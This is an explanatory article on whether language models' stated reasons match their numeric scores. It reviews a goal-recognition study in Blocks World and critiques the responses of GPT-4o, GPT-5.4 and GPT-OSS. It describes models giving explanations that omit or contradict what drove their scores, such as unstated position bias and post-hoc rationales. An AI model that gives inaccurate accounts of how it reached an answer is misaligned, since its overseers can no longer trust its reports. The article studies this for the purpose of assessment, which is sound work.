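# Faithfulness of language model reasoning traces to their numeric outputs

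## Background: reasoning traces, scores and goal recognition

A language model's reasoning trace is faithful to its numeric output to the degree that the reasons the model writes are the ones that produced the number. The number may be a probability, a grade or a statement of confidence. A reasoning trace is any text in which a model states its reasons, whether before or after the answer. People ask for reasons along with the number because the reasons seem to offer a way to check it. If a model calls an essay incoherent and then gives it nine out of ten, the reader knows that something has gone wrong. It is harder to say what the reader learns when the comments and the mark agree.

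Goal recognition is a convenient task for studying faithfulness. A recogniser uses a partial record of an agent's actions to score each goal the agent may be pursuing. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave this task to four language models and asked each for scores and an explanation. The evidence is a short list of actions and the experimenters know the true goal, so a reader can compare the score, the stated reasons and the facts.

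### How a model writes reasons and numbers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. For a prompt q and an answer made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

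p(x₁, …, x_T | q) = p(x₁ | q) · p(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · p(x_T | q, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A language model generates numbers the same way it generates other text, one token at a time. A reported score of 0.7 is just more tokens, and it need not equal any probability inside the model's computation. Because the model writes in order, each reasoning step can use only the prompt and the steps before it, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) points out.

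*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls a series of intermediate reasoning steps a "chain of thought". When the prompt included a few worked examples with the steps written out, large models wrote steps of their own before answering. With only eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model, reached the best accuracy of its day on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Writing out steps can therefore improve a model's answers, but this doesn't show that every step affects the answer or that the steps contain everything that matters. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, writes p for the prompt, c for a chain of thought sampled from the model given p, and a for an answer sampled given both p and c. This notation leaves open how much the answer depends on c, and a model could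 base its answer almost entirely on p.

Reasoning traces differ in where they appear relative to the answer and in who can read them. In the simplest case, the model writes out its reasoning where the user can see it and then gives a score, so the score tokens can depend on the reasoning tokens.

Reasoning models add hidden reasoning, which is text generated before the visible answer and often never shown to the user. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, calls the units of this text reasoning tokens. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) stresses on his blog that they are ordinary text, which the model writes into a scratchpad as part of its response. In the format of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, a special marker opens an "analysis" channel, and a parser sends whatever follows into a separate stream. According to *Reasoning Tokens*, a documentation page from OpenRouter, which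 passes requests on to many companies' models, most providers return this text, but some models, such as OpenAI's o-series, do not.

A post-hoc explanation comes after the score it explains. Gusmão and colleagues asked for this order in their prompt, with the scores first, the most likely goals next and the reasoning last. By the product above, the explanation's tokens cannot have influenced the score, though the score can influence all of them. This order alone does not make the explanation false. A person can answer first and then explain the answer accurately, and a model might in principle do so too. A single response can also mix these kinds. For example, a reasoning model may work through a problem in hidden text, write its scores, and then add a visible explanation that need not repeat the hidden text.

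### Consistency, faithfulness, correctness and calibration

Several properties of a trace and its score are easy to confuse. *Consistency* means that the reported score follows from the stated reasons, which anyone can check by reading the text. *Correctness* means that the goal the model ranks highest is the agent's actual goal. *Calibration* means that, across a collection of scores, events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. For example, about seventy of a hundred forecasts at 0.7 should come true. A single forecast cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

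Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They wrote about interpretation methods in general, including heat maps that mark the important words of an input, but later work on written explanations has adopted their definition. They mainly wanted to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A system trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing ones, but these may not describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

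An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine another system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decided. For much the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

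Two one-line answers show how the properties separate. Suppose a model must guess where a woman is going.

- "She has packed swimming goggles, so she is going to the pool: 0.9." She is in fact returning the goggles to her sister. The score follows from its stated reason, and the model has picked the wrong goal.
- "She has packed swimming goggles, so she is going to the pool: 0.9." She is indeed going to the pool, but the model would have given 0.9 to whichever destination came first in the list. The answer is right, and it follows from the stated reason, which had nothing to do with it.

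The two texts are identical, and no amount of rereading would tell them apart.

Mismatches between correctness and consistency also occur in practice. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, used a language model to judge whether each final answer matched the reasoning before it, regardless of whether the answer was right. It prints one wrong answer with consistent reasoning and one right answer with inconsistent reasoning, but these examples don't show how common such mismatches are. Liu and colleagues measured a related quantity. For each step in a chain, they identified which earlier steps are needed to justify it, then measured how much the model's probabilities for that step depended on other earlier text. They count this extra dependence as unfaithfulness. Across mathematical problems and questions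 that require several linked facts, unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent association with whether the answer was correct, so accuracy is a poor proxy for faithfulness. Unfaithfulness at the answer itself was, however, associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions.

Consistency is more informative, but mostly when it is absent. If the stated reasons call for one score and the model reports another, then something besides those reasons shaped the number, whether an unstated cue, a mistake or chance in sampling, and the text does not fully account for the score. This holds even if the model honestly weighed the reasons it lists and drew the wrong number from them. The list would then be accurate, but the text would omit the faulty step that led from the reasons to the number. Inconsistency does not show that the stated reasons had no influence.

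Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because an answer and its explanation can agree even if different processes inside the model produced them. They add that a model might use the same parameters for two outputs that contradict each other. A contradiction is therefore evidence about how well the text accounts for the score, but much weaker evidence about the model's internal structure. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using small synthetic problems. It argues that even a fully consistent chain cannot be distinguished from a post-hoc explanation just by reading it. Telling them apart requires altering a middle step and checking whether the final step changes, which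 is the idea behind several current tests.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same asymmetry on a larger scale. One counterexample disproves the claim that a method always gives faithful explanations, while proving it might require checking every possible input. Because any explanation simplifies the process it describes, counterexamples will nearly always turn up. They therefore recommend asking how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task and range of inputs. By that standard, a striking mismatch in one response shows that the trace failed there, but finding out how often traces fail requires counting failures across many responses.

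### The goal recognition problem

"Plan recognition is planning in reverse," wrote Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*. A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. A recogniser starts from actions and looks for the goal that explains them. The version of the problem that Gusmão and colleagues use has four given parts, ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩:

- Ξ, the planning domain, which lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the effects it has;
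- I, the initial state, the facts that hold at the start;
- 𝒢 = {G₁, …, Gₙ}, the candidate goals, each a set of facts to make true;
- O = ⟨a₁, …, a_k⟩, the observed actions in order.

One member of 𝒢 is the true goal, G*, which is not given to the recogniser. The recogniser returns a ranking of the candidates or a probability for each. Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, call goal recognition offline when all the observations arrive at once and online when they arrive bit by bit.

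In their 2009 formulation Ramírez and Geffner keep a goal if at least one optimal plan for it, meaning one of lowest cost, contains the observed actions in the right order. This sorts goals into possible and impossible without weighing them, and it breaks down when the agent wastes a move. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with Bayes' rule:

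P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here P(G) is the probability of the goal before any observation, and α makes the results sum to one. The likelihood P(O | G) depends on Δ, the cost of reaching G in a way that includes the observations minus the cost of reaching G in a way that does not. The odds that an agent pursuing G produces O are exp(−βΔ), where β is a positive constant, so the observations are more likely given G when Δ is smaller.

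Suppose an agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. One goal is directly above it, another is above and to the left, and a third is above and to the right. Moving up is on a shortest path to all three. But an agent heading for the goal directly above has to move up to avoid a detour, whereas an agent heading for either of the others could have started sideways without lengthening its path. If the three goals were equally likely beforehand, the one directly above now gets the highest probability. If the agent is actually heading for the goal on the left, a recogniser that reasons well from the evidence will still rank another goal first. Ramírez and Geffner call this outcome entirely reasonable, and it is a second reason, besides missing evidence, why a wrong answer doesn't prove bad reasoning.

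### Observability and Blocks World

Observability is the percentage of the agent's actions that the recogniser receives. If it receives k of the plan's m actions, observability is 100·k/m per cent. The observed actions keep their order, but the gaps may fall anywhere. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a is compatible with the observations b, d, a and with a, c, a, but not with b, d, c, because c comes before d in the plan. Both compatible sequences contain three of the plan's six actions, so observability is 50 per cent, but neither consists of the first three actions.

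The benchmark that Gusmão and colleagues drew on creates partial observations by keeping each action of a full plan at random, with a probability equal to the intended observability. Low observability therefore does not mean that the agent has only just begun. Even at 10 per cent, the only observed action may be the agent's last. If a reader assumes that the list is the unbroken start of a plan, some actions will look impossible because the steps that prepared them are missing.

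Blocks World is a standard planning problem with a table, some blocks and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. If nothing lies on top of a block, the hand can pick it up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Goals are arrangements of blocks, often towers that spell a word from top to bottom.

In one such problem from Ramírez and Geffner, a single tower reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from the top, and the candidate words are "year", "yeast" and "tray". The recogniser is given three actions in order: the hand unstacks T from A, unstacks R from E, and picks T up from the table. Some actions are missing from this list, since S was on T and must have moved first, and A must have come off R between the first two observations. Because of the last action, only "tray" has an optimal plan that includes all three. T belongs at the top of "tray", so an efficient agent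 has to put it aside and pick it up later. In "yeast", T is the bottom block and can stay on the table, and "year" has no T.

### Landmarks and the landmark score

Comparing whole plans for every goal is slow. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, proposed a cheaper kind of evidence, landmarks, which are facts or actions that no plan for a given goal can avoid. To get block A onto block B, for instance, the hand must at some point hold A while B is clear. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning itself, so practical methods settle for a subset, which they compute once per problem. Gusmão and colleagues give the landmark score of a goal G as a simple fraction, where L(G) is the set of its landmarks:

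score(G, O) = (number of landmarks in L(G) that appear in O) / (number of landmarks in L(G))

The recogniser returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie. The number of goals it returns is the spread.

Gusmão and colleagues define a landmark as an action that any agent pursuing the goal must execute, but the method they cite and compare against counts facts. That method, described in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019), counts landmark facts that hold in the initial state and those among the preconditions and effects of each observed action. When it finds a landmark, it also counts the landmarks that must have come before it, which partly makes up for gaps in the observations. The formula above is best read as a simplified description of that procedure.

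The 2019 paper works through a Blocks World problem with the candidate words RED, BED and SAD. After the recogniser has observed the hand unstack E from A and stack it on D, 6 of RED's 10 landmarks have been achieved, compared with 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD. Three of RED's six were already achieved in the initial state. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) found in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* that leaving such landmarks out improves recognition.

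Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi also describe two refinements of the plain fraction. One averages progress over the facts that make up a goal, and the other gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share.

| Scoring rule | RED | BED | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction of landmarks | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average over the goal's separate facts | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Rarer landmarks weigh more | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

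RED always ranks first, but the order of BED and SAD depends on the rule used to combine the evidence. The scores also differ between rules, even though the observations and landmarks are the same. An explanation that only lists the evidence is therefore compatible with a range of scores, and a reader can call the explanation and the score inconsistent only if the score falls outside that range.

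This constructed example uses the plain fraction to illustrate a clear match and a clear mismatch. Three goals have 4, 5 and 4 landmarks, and the recogniser has observed 2, 1 and 1 of them, respectively.

| Goal | Landmarks observed | Landmark score | Score after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The last column divides each score by the sum of the scores, 0.95. The landmark method compares the fractions without this step. The table includes it for illustration, because Gusmão and colleagues asked their language models for scores that sum to one. The normalised scores are not calibrated probabilities, since 0.53 is goal A's share of the total, and goals with that share will not necessarily turn out to be correct 53 per cent of the time.

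An explanation that fits these numbers is "A leads because half of its landmarks have appeared, against a quarter for C and a fifth for B." One that does not fit is "A leads, and B and C are equally likely, because one landmark of each has appeared." The count in the second explanation is accurate, but B and C have different scores, and the explanation omits the landmark totals that account for the difference. The omission is easy to identify here because the scoring rule is given. A language model's scores come with no such rule. The model could produce 0.53, 0.21 and 0.26 by favouring whichever goal was listed first, then count the landmarks and write the fitting explanation word for word.

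## How stated reasons and scores come apart in goal recognition

Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models that do well on familiar planning problems can also infer goals from actions. They gave every model the same four-part prompt. The first part assigns the model the role of an expert in goal recognition and describes the inputs. The second tells the model to give each candidate goal a likelihood between 0 and 1, with the scores summing to one, then list the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. The third states the problem in PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems. The fourth is a template that the model must follow exactly so that a program can read the answer. The prompt includes no worked examples and no warning that the list of observed actions may have gaps.

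Gusmão and colleagues asked for the explanation as evidence of how the model decided, although they also call it a post-hoc rationale. These two descriptions are in tension, and it matters a lot how well the explanations fit the scores.

Gusmão and colleagues tested four models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are commercial OpenAI models, and GPT-5.4 was the company's most advanced at the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B are open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own machine. The problems came from four of the fifteen domains in a public benchmark, which Pereira and colleagues built partly by adding larger problems to Ramírez and Geffner's.

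| Domain | Problems | Candidate goals (average) | Actions in a full plan (average) | Why they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 1,076 | 20.3 | 14.5 | Familiar vocabulary, so failures point to poor use of evidence |
| Campus | 75 | 2.0 | 5.4 | A minimum check of competence |
| Driverlog | 364 | 7.1 | 21.7 | Everyday logistics with drivers, trucks and packages |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 364 | 7.3 | 51.9 | Long plans with many objects to track |

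An answer counts as correct if the true goal is among those the model returns, so a model that gives every candidate the same score is always counted as correct. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision, which for a correct answer is one divided by the number of goals returned.

The paper prints twenty of the models' responses, all from Blocks World. Most of the goals in them are towers of blocks that spell words. For example, the facts (ON M O) and (ON O W) spell "mow".

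### Scores that follow from the reasons

GPT-OSS produced the closest match between stated reasons and score. Its input was a single action, stacking D on E. According to its explanation, it identified the facts that held after that action, counted how many of them belonged to each goal, and divided each count by the total for all goals. Hypothesis 19 had three such facts, no other goal had more than two, and the total was 35. The rule therefore gives hypothesis 19 a score of 3/35, or 0.0857, which matches the reported score. The total is also plausible, because the other goals would have to account for 32 facts at no more than two each. That takes at least sixteen goals, and a Blocks World problem has about twenty candidates.

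Even this explanation contains a mistake. GPT-OSS credited the observed action, stacking D on E, with contributing to all three facts: D is on E, E is on the table, and W is clear. The action brings about only the first, which also belongs to hypothesis 12, so hypothesis 19 leads only because of facts that were already true. A reader can find this flaw because GPT-OSS stated its rule and the score follows it exactly. That match doesn't prove that the counting produced the score, though GPT-OSS is a reasoning model and could have done the count in its hidden reasoning before it answered.

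GPT-4o's explanations contain no such arithmetic. In one case, the hand had picked up A, stacked A on S and stacked C on A. GPT-4o correctly chose "cash", citing C on A and A on S, and said that other goals might use the same blocks in a different arrangement. This explanation supports the ranking well but gives no way to work out how far ahead "cash" should be.

### Scores that ignore or contradict the reasons

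In another GPT-4o response, the only observed action was stacking O on R. GPT-4o wrote that the agent could be pursuing any goal with O on R, which separates some candidates from the rest, but then gave every goal the same score. Gusmão and colleagues describe this as a collapse to equal scores without explanation. That is slightly unfair, because GPT-4o did give the reason that one action could be a step towards many arrangements.

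GPT-4o's reason is a poor one even if its premises are accepted. It wrote that O had been on the table before the move, though strictly the hand must already have been holding O. A block on the table doesn't obstruct anything, so an efficient agent would pick it up and put it on R only if the goal needed it there. Goals with O on R should therefore have scored higher. As a guide to how much one action can reveal, Ramírez and Geffner calculated goal probabilities for Blocks World problems with twenty candidate words. With 10 per cent of the actions observed, an average of six words tied for most likely. Evidence this early is usually enough to rule out a twenty-way tie but not to identify a single most likely word.

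A similar clue goes unused in a response where the hand unstacks R from P, picks up P and picks up R. GPT-4o described the agent as manipulating R and P, then chose "raw", which contains R but not P. Its stated reason was that the actions clear the top of R. But the hand can only unstack a clear block, so R was clear from the start and the move cleared P. Picking P up from the table is evidence against "raw", because an efficient agent building "raw" would have left P alone. This conflict is milder than the tie over O and R, since R did move and "raw" does need it. Gusmão and colleagues write in their discussion that the scores don't take P into account, but in their caption they attribute the failure to the limited observations.

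At 70 per cent observability, the mismatch between GPT-4o's reasoning and its scores was much starker. GPT-4o first said that the final state must have T on H, A on W, and R on the table, which would fit a tower such as "thaw". It then gave a score of 1.0 to "mow", which has M on O and O on W. Gusmão and colleagues object that M and O appear in neither the observations nor the earlier reasoning. They are right about O, but M does appear in one of the actions GPT-4o listed, stacking T on M.

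The bigger problem is that GPT-4o's stated reasons rule out the goal to which it gave all the probability. Its explanation lists A on W as a requirement, but that goal is a tower with O on W, and only one block can sit directly on another. The explanation also describes W as clear in that tower, although O is on top of it. Something besides the stated reasons must have shaped this score, and the text doesn't identify it.

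GPT-5.4 applied the rules more carefully, but one of its longer explanations contradicts itself. The observed actions were stacking O on W and unstacking R from P. GPT-5.4 listed only four goals with O on W, hypotheses 5, 6, 14 and 16, and called all the others inconsistent with that placement. According to Gusmão and colleagues, the true goal was among those four. GPT-5.4 then turned to hypothesis 20, "paw", which needs A on W, and wrote that O would have to come off again. It still gave "paw" the highest score, on the grounds that unstacking R leaves P clear, as "paw" requires. Later it justified scores of zero for the remaining goals partly by their conflict with O on W, a test that would give "paw" zero as well.

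Clearing P does not even favour "paw" over all four of the goals that GPT-5.4 had kept, because hypothesis 14, "power", also has P at the top. "Power" includes O on W as well, and GPT-5.4 had written that both actions fit it well. But in its closing comparison, GPT-5.4 left "power" out of the goals that receive some support and added hypothesis 21, which it had not discussed.

It also overlooked the order of the actions. Towers must be built from the bottom up, so an agent building "power" would have to move R into place before putting O on W. Hypotheses 5 and 6 need R on O and O on W, and the observed order could be efficient for either. The top score for "paw" agrees with the passage about clearing P but conflicts with the passage about O on W. A reader who skipped to the end would find a reason for the score and might miss the contradiction.

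### Scores that follow from a mistake

Gusmão and colleagues also describe some responses as contradictions even though the score follows well enough from what the model wrote. In one case, the only observed action was putting D down on the table. GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal mentions D on the table or in any arrangement that would single out a goal, and it scored all the goals equally. They read this as a claim that no goal mentions D, and they point out that several do. They call the response confabulation, meaning a plausible justification that contradicts the model's own scores.

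The scores, however, follow from the premise. If no goal involved D, putting it down would reveal little about the agent's goal, and equal scores would be sensible. GPT-4o's mistake was misreading the list of goals. A user could catch this error by checking the premise against that list, but comparing the explanation with the scores would not reveal it. The answer also counted as correct, because all the candidates tied, including the true one. With about twenty candidates, its precision would be around 5 per cent.

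Gusmão and colleagues apply the same label to a response about picking up P. GPT-4o wrote that it had given higher scores to goals involving P, and it returned eight of the 21 candidate goals. Gusmão and colleagues object that the true goal does not prominently involve P. That makes the answer wrong, but it doesn't show that the scores contradict the stated reasons. They would contradict them only if some of the eight top goals had nothing to do with P, and the paper doesn't list those goals.

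GPT-5.4 made a more elaborate mistake with a complete plan of four actions. The hand picked up U, stacked it on T, picked up C and stacked it on U. GPT-5.4 correctly worked out the resulting tower and noted that every fact in the goal "cut" now held. It still gave the highest score to "curt", on the grounds that the agent seemed to be partway through a larger tower. Ranking "curt" above "cut" follows from that premise, but the premise was false because the agent had finished.

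The prompt did not tell GPT-5.4 that the plan was complete, so looking further ahead was partly excusable. Gusmão and colleagues cite this response twice, once as an example of a principled strategy for partial observations and once as a failure under full observability. But the rules of Blocks World also count against "curt". GPT-5.4 suggested that the agent might be building the upper part of the tower first. The hand moves one block at a time, so it cannot slide R in underneath U and C. "Curt" takes six actions from the initial state, but after the four that the agent took, it would take ten more, starting with taking the tower apart. A check for consistency alone would pass GPT-5.4's explanation because it accounts for the ranking, even though it is wrong about the game.

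### How far the excerpts support the general claim

Gusmão and colleagues write that, across all cases, GPT-4o's scores do not reflect the evidence named in its reasoning, and that its reasoning omits the evidence that drives the scores. They describe the model as "consistently inconsistent" at every level of observability.

In one example, the hand picks up O and GPT-4o chooses "mow". According to the caption, GPT-4o correctly identified the most likely goal. The discussion criticises it for picking one goal when several others were equally compatible with the action, and for factual errors about preconditions. Both could be partly right if "mow" was the true goal and GPT-4o chose it by luck. But if other goals were equally compatible, no single goal was most likely. GPT-4o's main argument is that picking up O is a sensible first step towards "mow". It would be just as sensible for other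 goals that place O on another block, so the explanation supports a high score for "mow" but not a higher score than for those goals.

The other response is too vague to assess. After a long series of moves, GPT-4o wrote that unstacking B from G and putting it on J suggested an effort to get A onto J. It then chose two goals, both wrong, with "a focus on initial D/J/A to H projects". Gusmão and colleagues object that the observations do not support a relation between A and J, though GPT-4o also listed stacking A on J among the observed actions. The excerpt does not include the list of actions, so a reader can't use it to check whether the objection is right.

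| What GPT-4o observed | Observability | Do the scores follow from the stated reasons? | Did it return the true goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up O | 10% | They support the choice but not its lead | Yes, going by the caption |
| Put down D | 10% | Yes, from a false premise | Yes, in a tie of all goals |
| Pick up P | 10% | No visible conflict | No |
| Stack O on R | 10% | No | Yes, in a tie of all goals |
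| Build C on A on S | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Unstack R from P, pick up P, pick up R | 30% | Only in part | No |
| Many moves, including B onto J | 70% | Too vague to tell | No |
| Moves of T, R and A | 70% | No | No |

Two of the eight responses clearly fit the first half of the summary, and the one about R and P partly fits it. The "cash" response is a clear exception and the only one the discussion does not cite. None of the eight comes from 50 or 100 per cent observability, so they cannot illustrate a pattern at every level. The table gives another reason not to use accuracy as a measure of consistency. The tie over O and R counted as a correct answer, although it is one of the clearest mismatches.

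The second half of the summary claims that the reasoning omits the evidence driving a score. The text alone can't establish this, because it doesn't reveal what drove the score. The response that gave "mow" 1.0 comes closest to supporting the claim, because its stated reasons exclude the winning goal. For the other responses, the claim is a guess about the model's internal process.

Gusmão and colleagues write that all the models struggle to turn stated reasoning into consistent scores. However, they call GPT-OSS's reasoning more consistent, and its fact-counting response supports this. Qwen 3.5 often returned an empty answer, with no explanation to compare with a score.

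Gusmão and colleagues gave four models 1,879 problems each, for a total of 7,516 requests, but print only twenty deliberately selected responses, all from one domain. The excerpts include the explanations but not the full lists of scores, so a reader can seldom check more than the top choice. Each model attempted each problem once, and a second attempt might have produced a different score, explanation or both. The researchers do not report how many responses they read, how they judged them, or how often any model's explanations and scores mismatched. Their general claim may still be true of the responses they did not print.

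Some of the missing context is public in the *Goal and Plan Recognition Dataset*, the benchmark's online repository, which lists each problem's candidate goals, true goal and observed actions. Anyone who matched an excerpt to its problem could check how many goals mention D, or whether the hand ever put A on J. The benchmark does not include the models' scores.

### Position in the list as an unstated cause

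A score might have come from the order of the candidate goals rather than from the stated reasons. Gusmão and colleagues report that all four models neglect goals in the middle of the list and that GPT-4o strongly tends to favour the first. None of the printed explanations gives a goal's place in the list as a reason for its score, so if order did affect the scores, the explanations omitted it.

This experiment provides little evidence of position bias. Gusmão and colleagues give no figures for it and recommend varying the order of the goals in future work. They attribute the effect to weakening attention in the middle of the list, but they did not measure attention. In the excerpts, GPT-4o chose "mow" both after the hand picked up O and after the moves of T, R and A, when its own stated reasons excluded that word. Position bias would be a plausible explanation if "mow" came first in both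 lists, but the excerpts do not give its position.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in each of the four positions and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions. When models answered directly, without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They also hid the answer in one of twenty documents, a set closer in length to a Blocks World goal list. In English, the gap on this task was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

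Those figures make a strong middle-of-the-list effect less likely in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o, but they are not conclusive for either model. Li and colleagues did not test any of the four models used in the goal recognition study, and a model with a small gap in one setting can have a large gap in another. GPT-5.2's gap on multiple-choice questions reached 20.8 points in Chinese, even when it was prompted to think step by step.

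Reasoning before answering usually narrowed the gap in English, and models with a built-in thinking mode showed almost no gap. In contrast, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that asking for reasoning first made estimated position bias several times larger in three of four small models choosing between options. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.172 to 2.628. In the fourth model, Qwen 3 8B, the bias reversed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141. The paper suggests that the reasoning may rationalise a preference for a position instead of correcting it.

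The tasks may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice question has a right answer, while a choice that depends on preferences may not. Goal recognition from one or two actions falls in between, because there is a true goal but the evidence often fits several candidates equally well, and their order in the list could easily decide which one scores highest. Shuffling the candidates and rerunning the problem would help test this. If GPT-4o's score of 1.0 repeatedly moved from "mow" to whichever goal took its place in the list, position would account for the score, no matter how much the explanation discussed T, A and R.

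## How the match varies with the share of actions observed

If a model's scores follow from the actions it has seen, its answers should improve as it sees more of them. Gusmão and colleagues tested this at five levels of observability, from 10 to 100 per cent. Their results show a good deal about how well each model uses evidence, but much less about whether its explanations account for its scores.

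### Accuracy, precision and spread

Accuracy gives full credit to any answer that includes the true goal, while precision divides that credit by the number of goals returned. Both are averaged over many problems. The spread reported below is the average number of goals returned per problem. Suppose a model returns the true goal alone on one problem, the true goal tied with three others on a second, and two wrong goals on a third. Its accuracy is 67 per cent, its precision is 42 per cent and its spread is 2.3.

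These are the accuracies across all four domains, in per cent:

| Recogniser | 10% observed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Spread and precision change the picture, especially at the sparse end:

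| Recogniser | Spread at 10% | 30% | 100% | Precision at 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 39.4 | 54.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 22.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 32.1 |

When 10 per cent of the actions are observed, GPT-OSS is more than 20 points more accurate than the landmark method, but it returns almost five goals per problem and its precision is lower. When all the actions are observed, it returns few extra goals and has the highest precision of any method.

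GPT-4o's accuracy drops by 12 points at 30 per cent observability and recovers only when the model is given the whole plan. Gusmão and colleagues nevertheless call its accuracy flat, because it starts at 44.3 per cent and ends at 44.8. GPT-5.4's accuracy drops by 10 points at the same level. Each level below 100 per cent has 429 problems, so drops of this size are unlikely to be chance, although the researchers give no error bars.

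Much of the dip is due to the shrinking spread. Between 10 and 30 per cent of actions observed, GPT-4o's average answer went from about four goals to about two, and a shorter list is more likely to leave out the true goal. Precision adjusts for list length, because a recogniser that picks s of n goals at random is correct with probability s/n and then earns a credit of 1/s, so its expected precision is 1/n however many goals it picks. As both models named fewer goals across the dip, GPT-4o's precision barely changed and GPT-5.4's rose, so neither got worse at singling out the true goal, though neither got much better.

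Gusmão and colleagues attribute the later rise in GPT-4o's precision solely to its falling spread, which gives the model slightly too little credit. If GPT-4o had shortened its lists at random, its accuracy would have fallen in proportion and its precision would have stayed the same. Because its precision rose, it must have dropped wrong goals at a higher rate than true ones.

The improvement depends on the domain. In Blocks World, where random guessing would give a precision of about 5 per cent, GPT-4o's precision rose from 14.1 per cent at the lowest observability to 26.2 per cent at the highest. In Dock-Worker Robots, where guessing would give about 14 per cent, GPT-4o scored between 13.1 and 19.4 per cent. Its lowest score came at full observability, when it saw the entire plan, which averaged 52 actions. GPT-4o seems to have benefited from seeing more actions when the plans were short,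 but hardly at all when they were long.

The final column also covers a different mix of problems. A full plan yields only one set of observations, so there are 163 problems at 100 per cent. The easy Campus domain makes up 9 per cent of these, compared with 3.5 per cent at the other levels, and GPT-4o solved every Campus problem. With the mix used at the other levels, its accuracy at full observability would be about 41 per cent, lower than at the lowest level of observability.

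In Gusmão and colleagues' results, GPT-OSS's accuracy rises at every step as evidence accumulates, both overall and separately in Blocks World, Driverlog and Dock-Worker Robots. It falls only in Campus, from 14 correct answers out of 15 to 13. GPT-5.4 also improves at every step after 30 per cent. These results contradict the claim in their discussion that no model reliably improves with more evidence.

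A rising curve is good evidence that a model's answers depend on the observations, but a flat one is harder to interpret. GPT-4o appears to use some of the evidence, though badly, whereas Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on prior knowledge of a domain and fails to integrate new evidence. GPT-4o halved the length of its lists when given more observations, which would be unexpected if it ignored them. In Blocks World, its precision at 10 per cent was nearly three times that of guesswork, and prior knowledge would not explain this unless the true goals can be guessed from the list of candidates alone.

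Accuracy, precision and spread are calculated without the explanations, so they do not show whether the explanations are faithful. GPT-OSS could reach 96.9 per cent by a process very different from the one given in its explanations. A model that always chose the first goal in the list would have a flat curve, but its explanations would be perfectly faithful if they reported that rule.

### Gaps that make a plan look impossible

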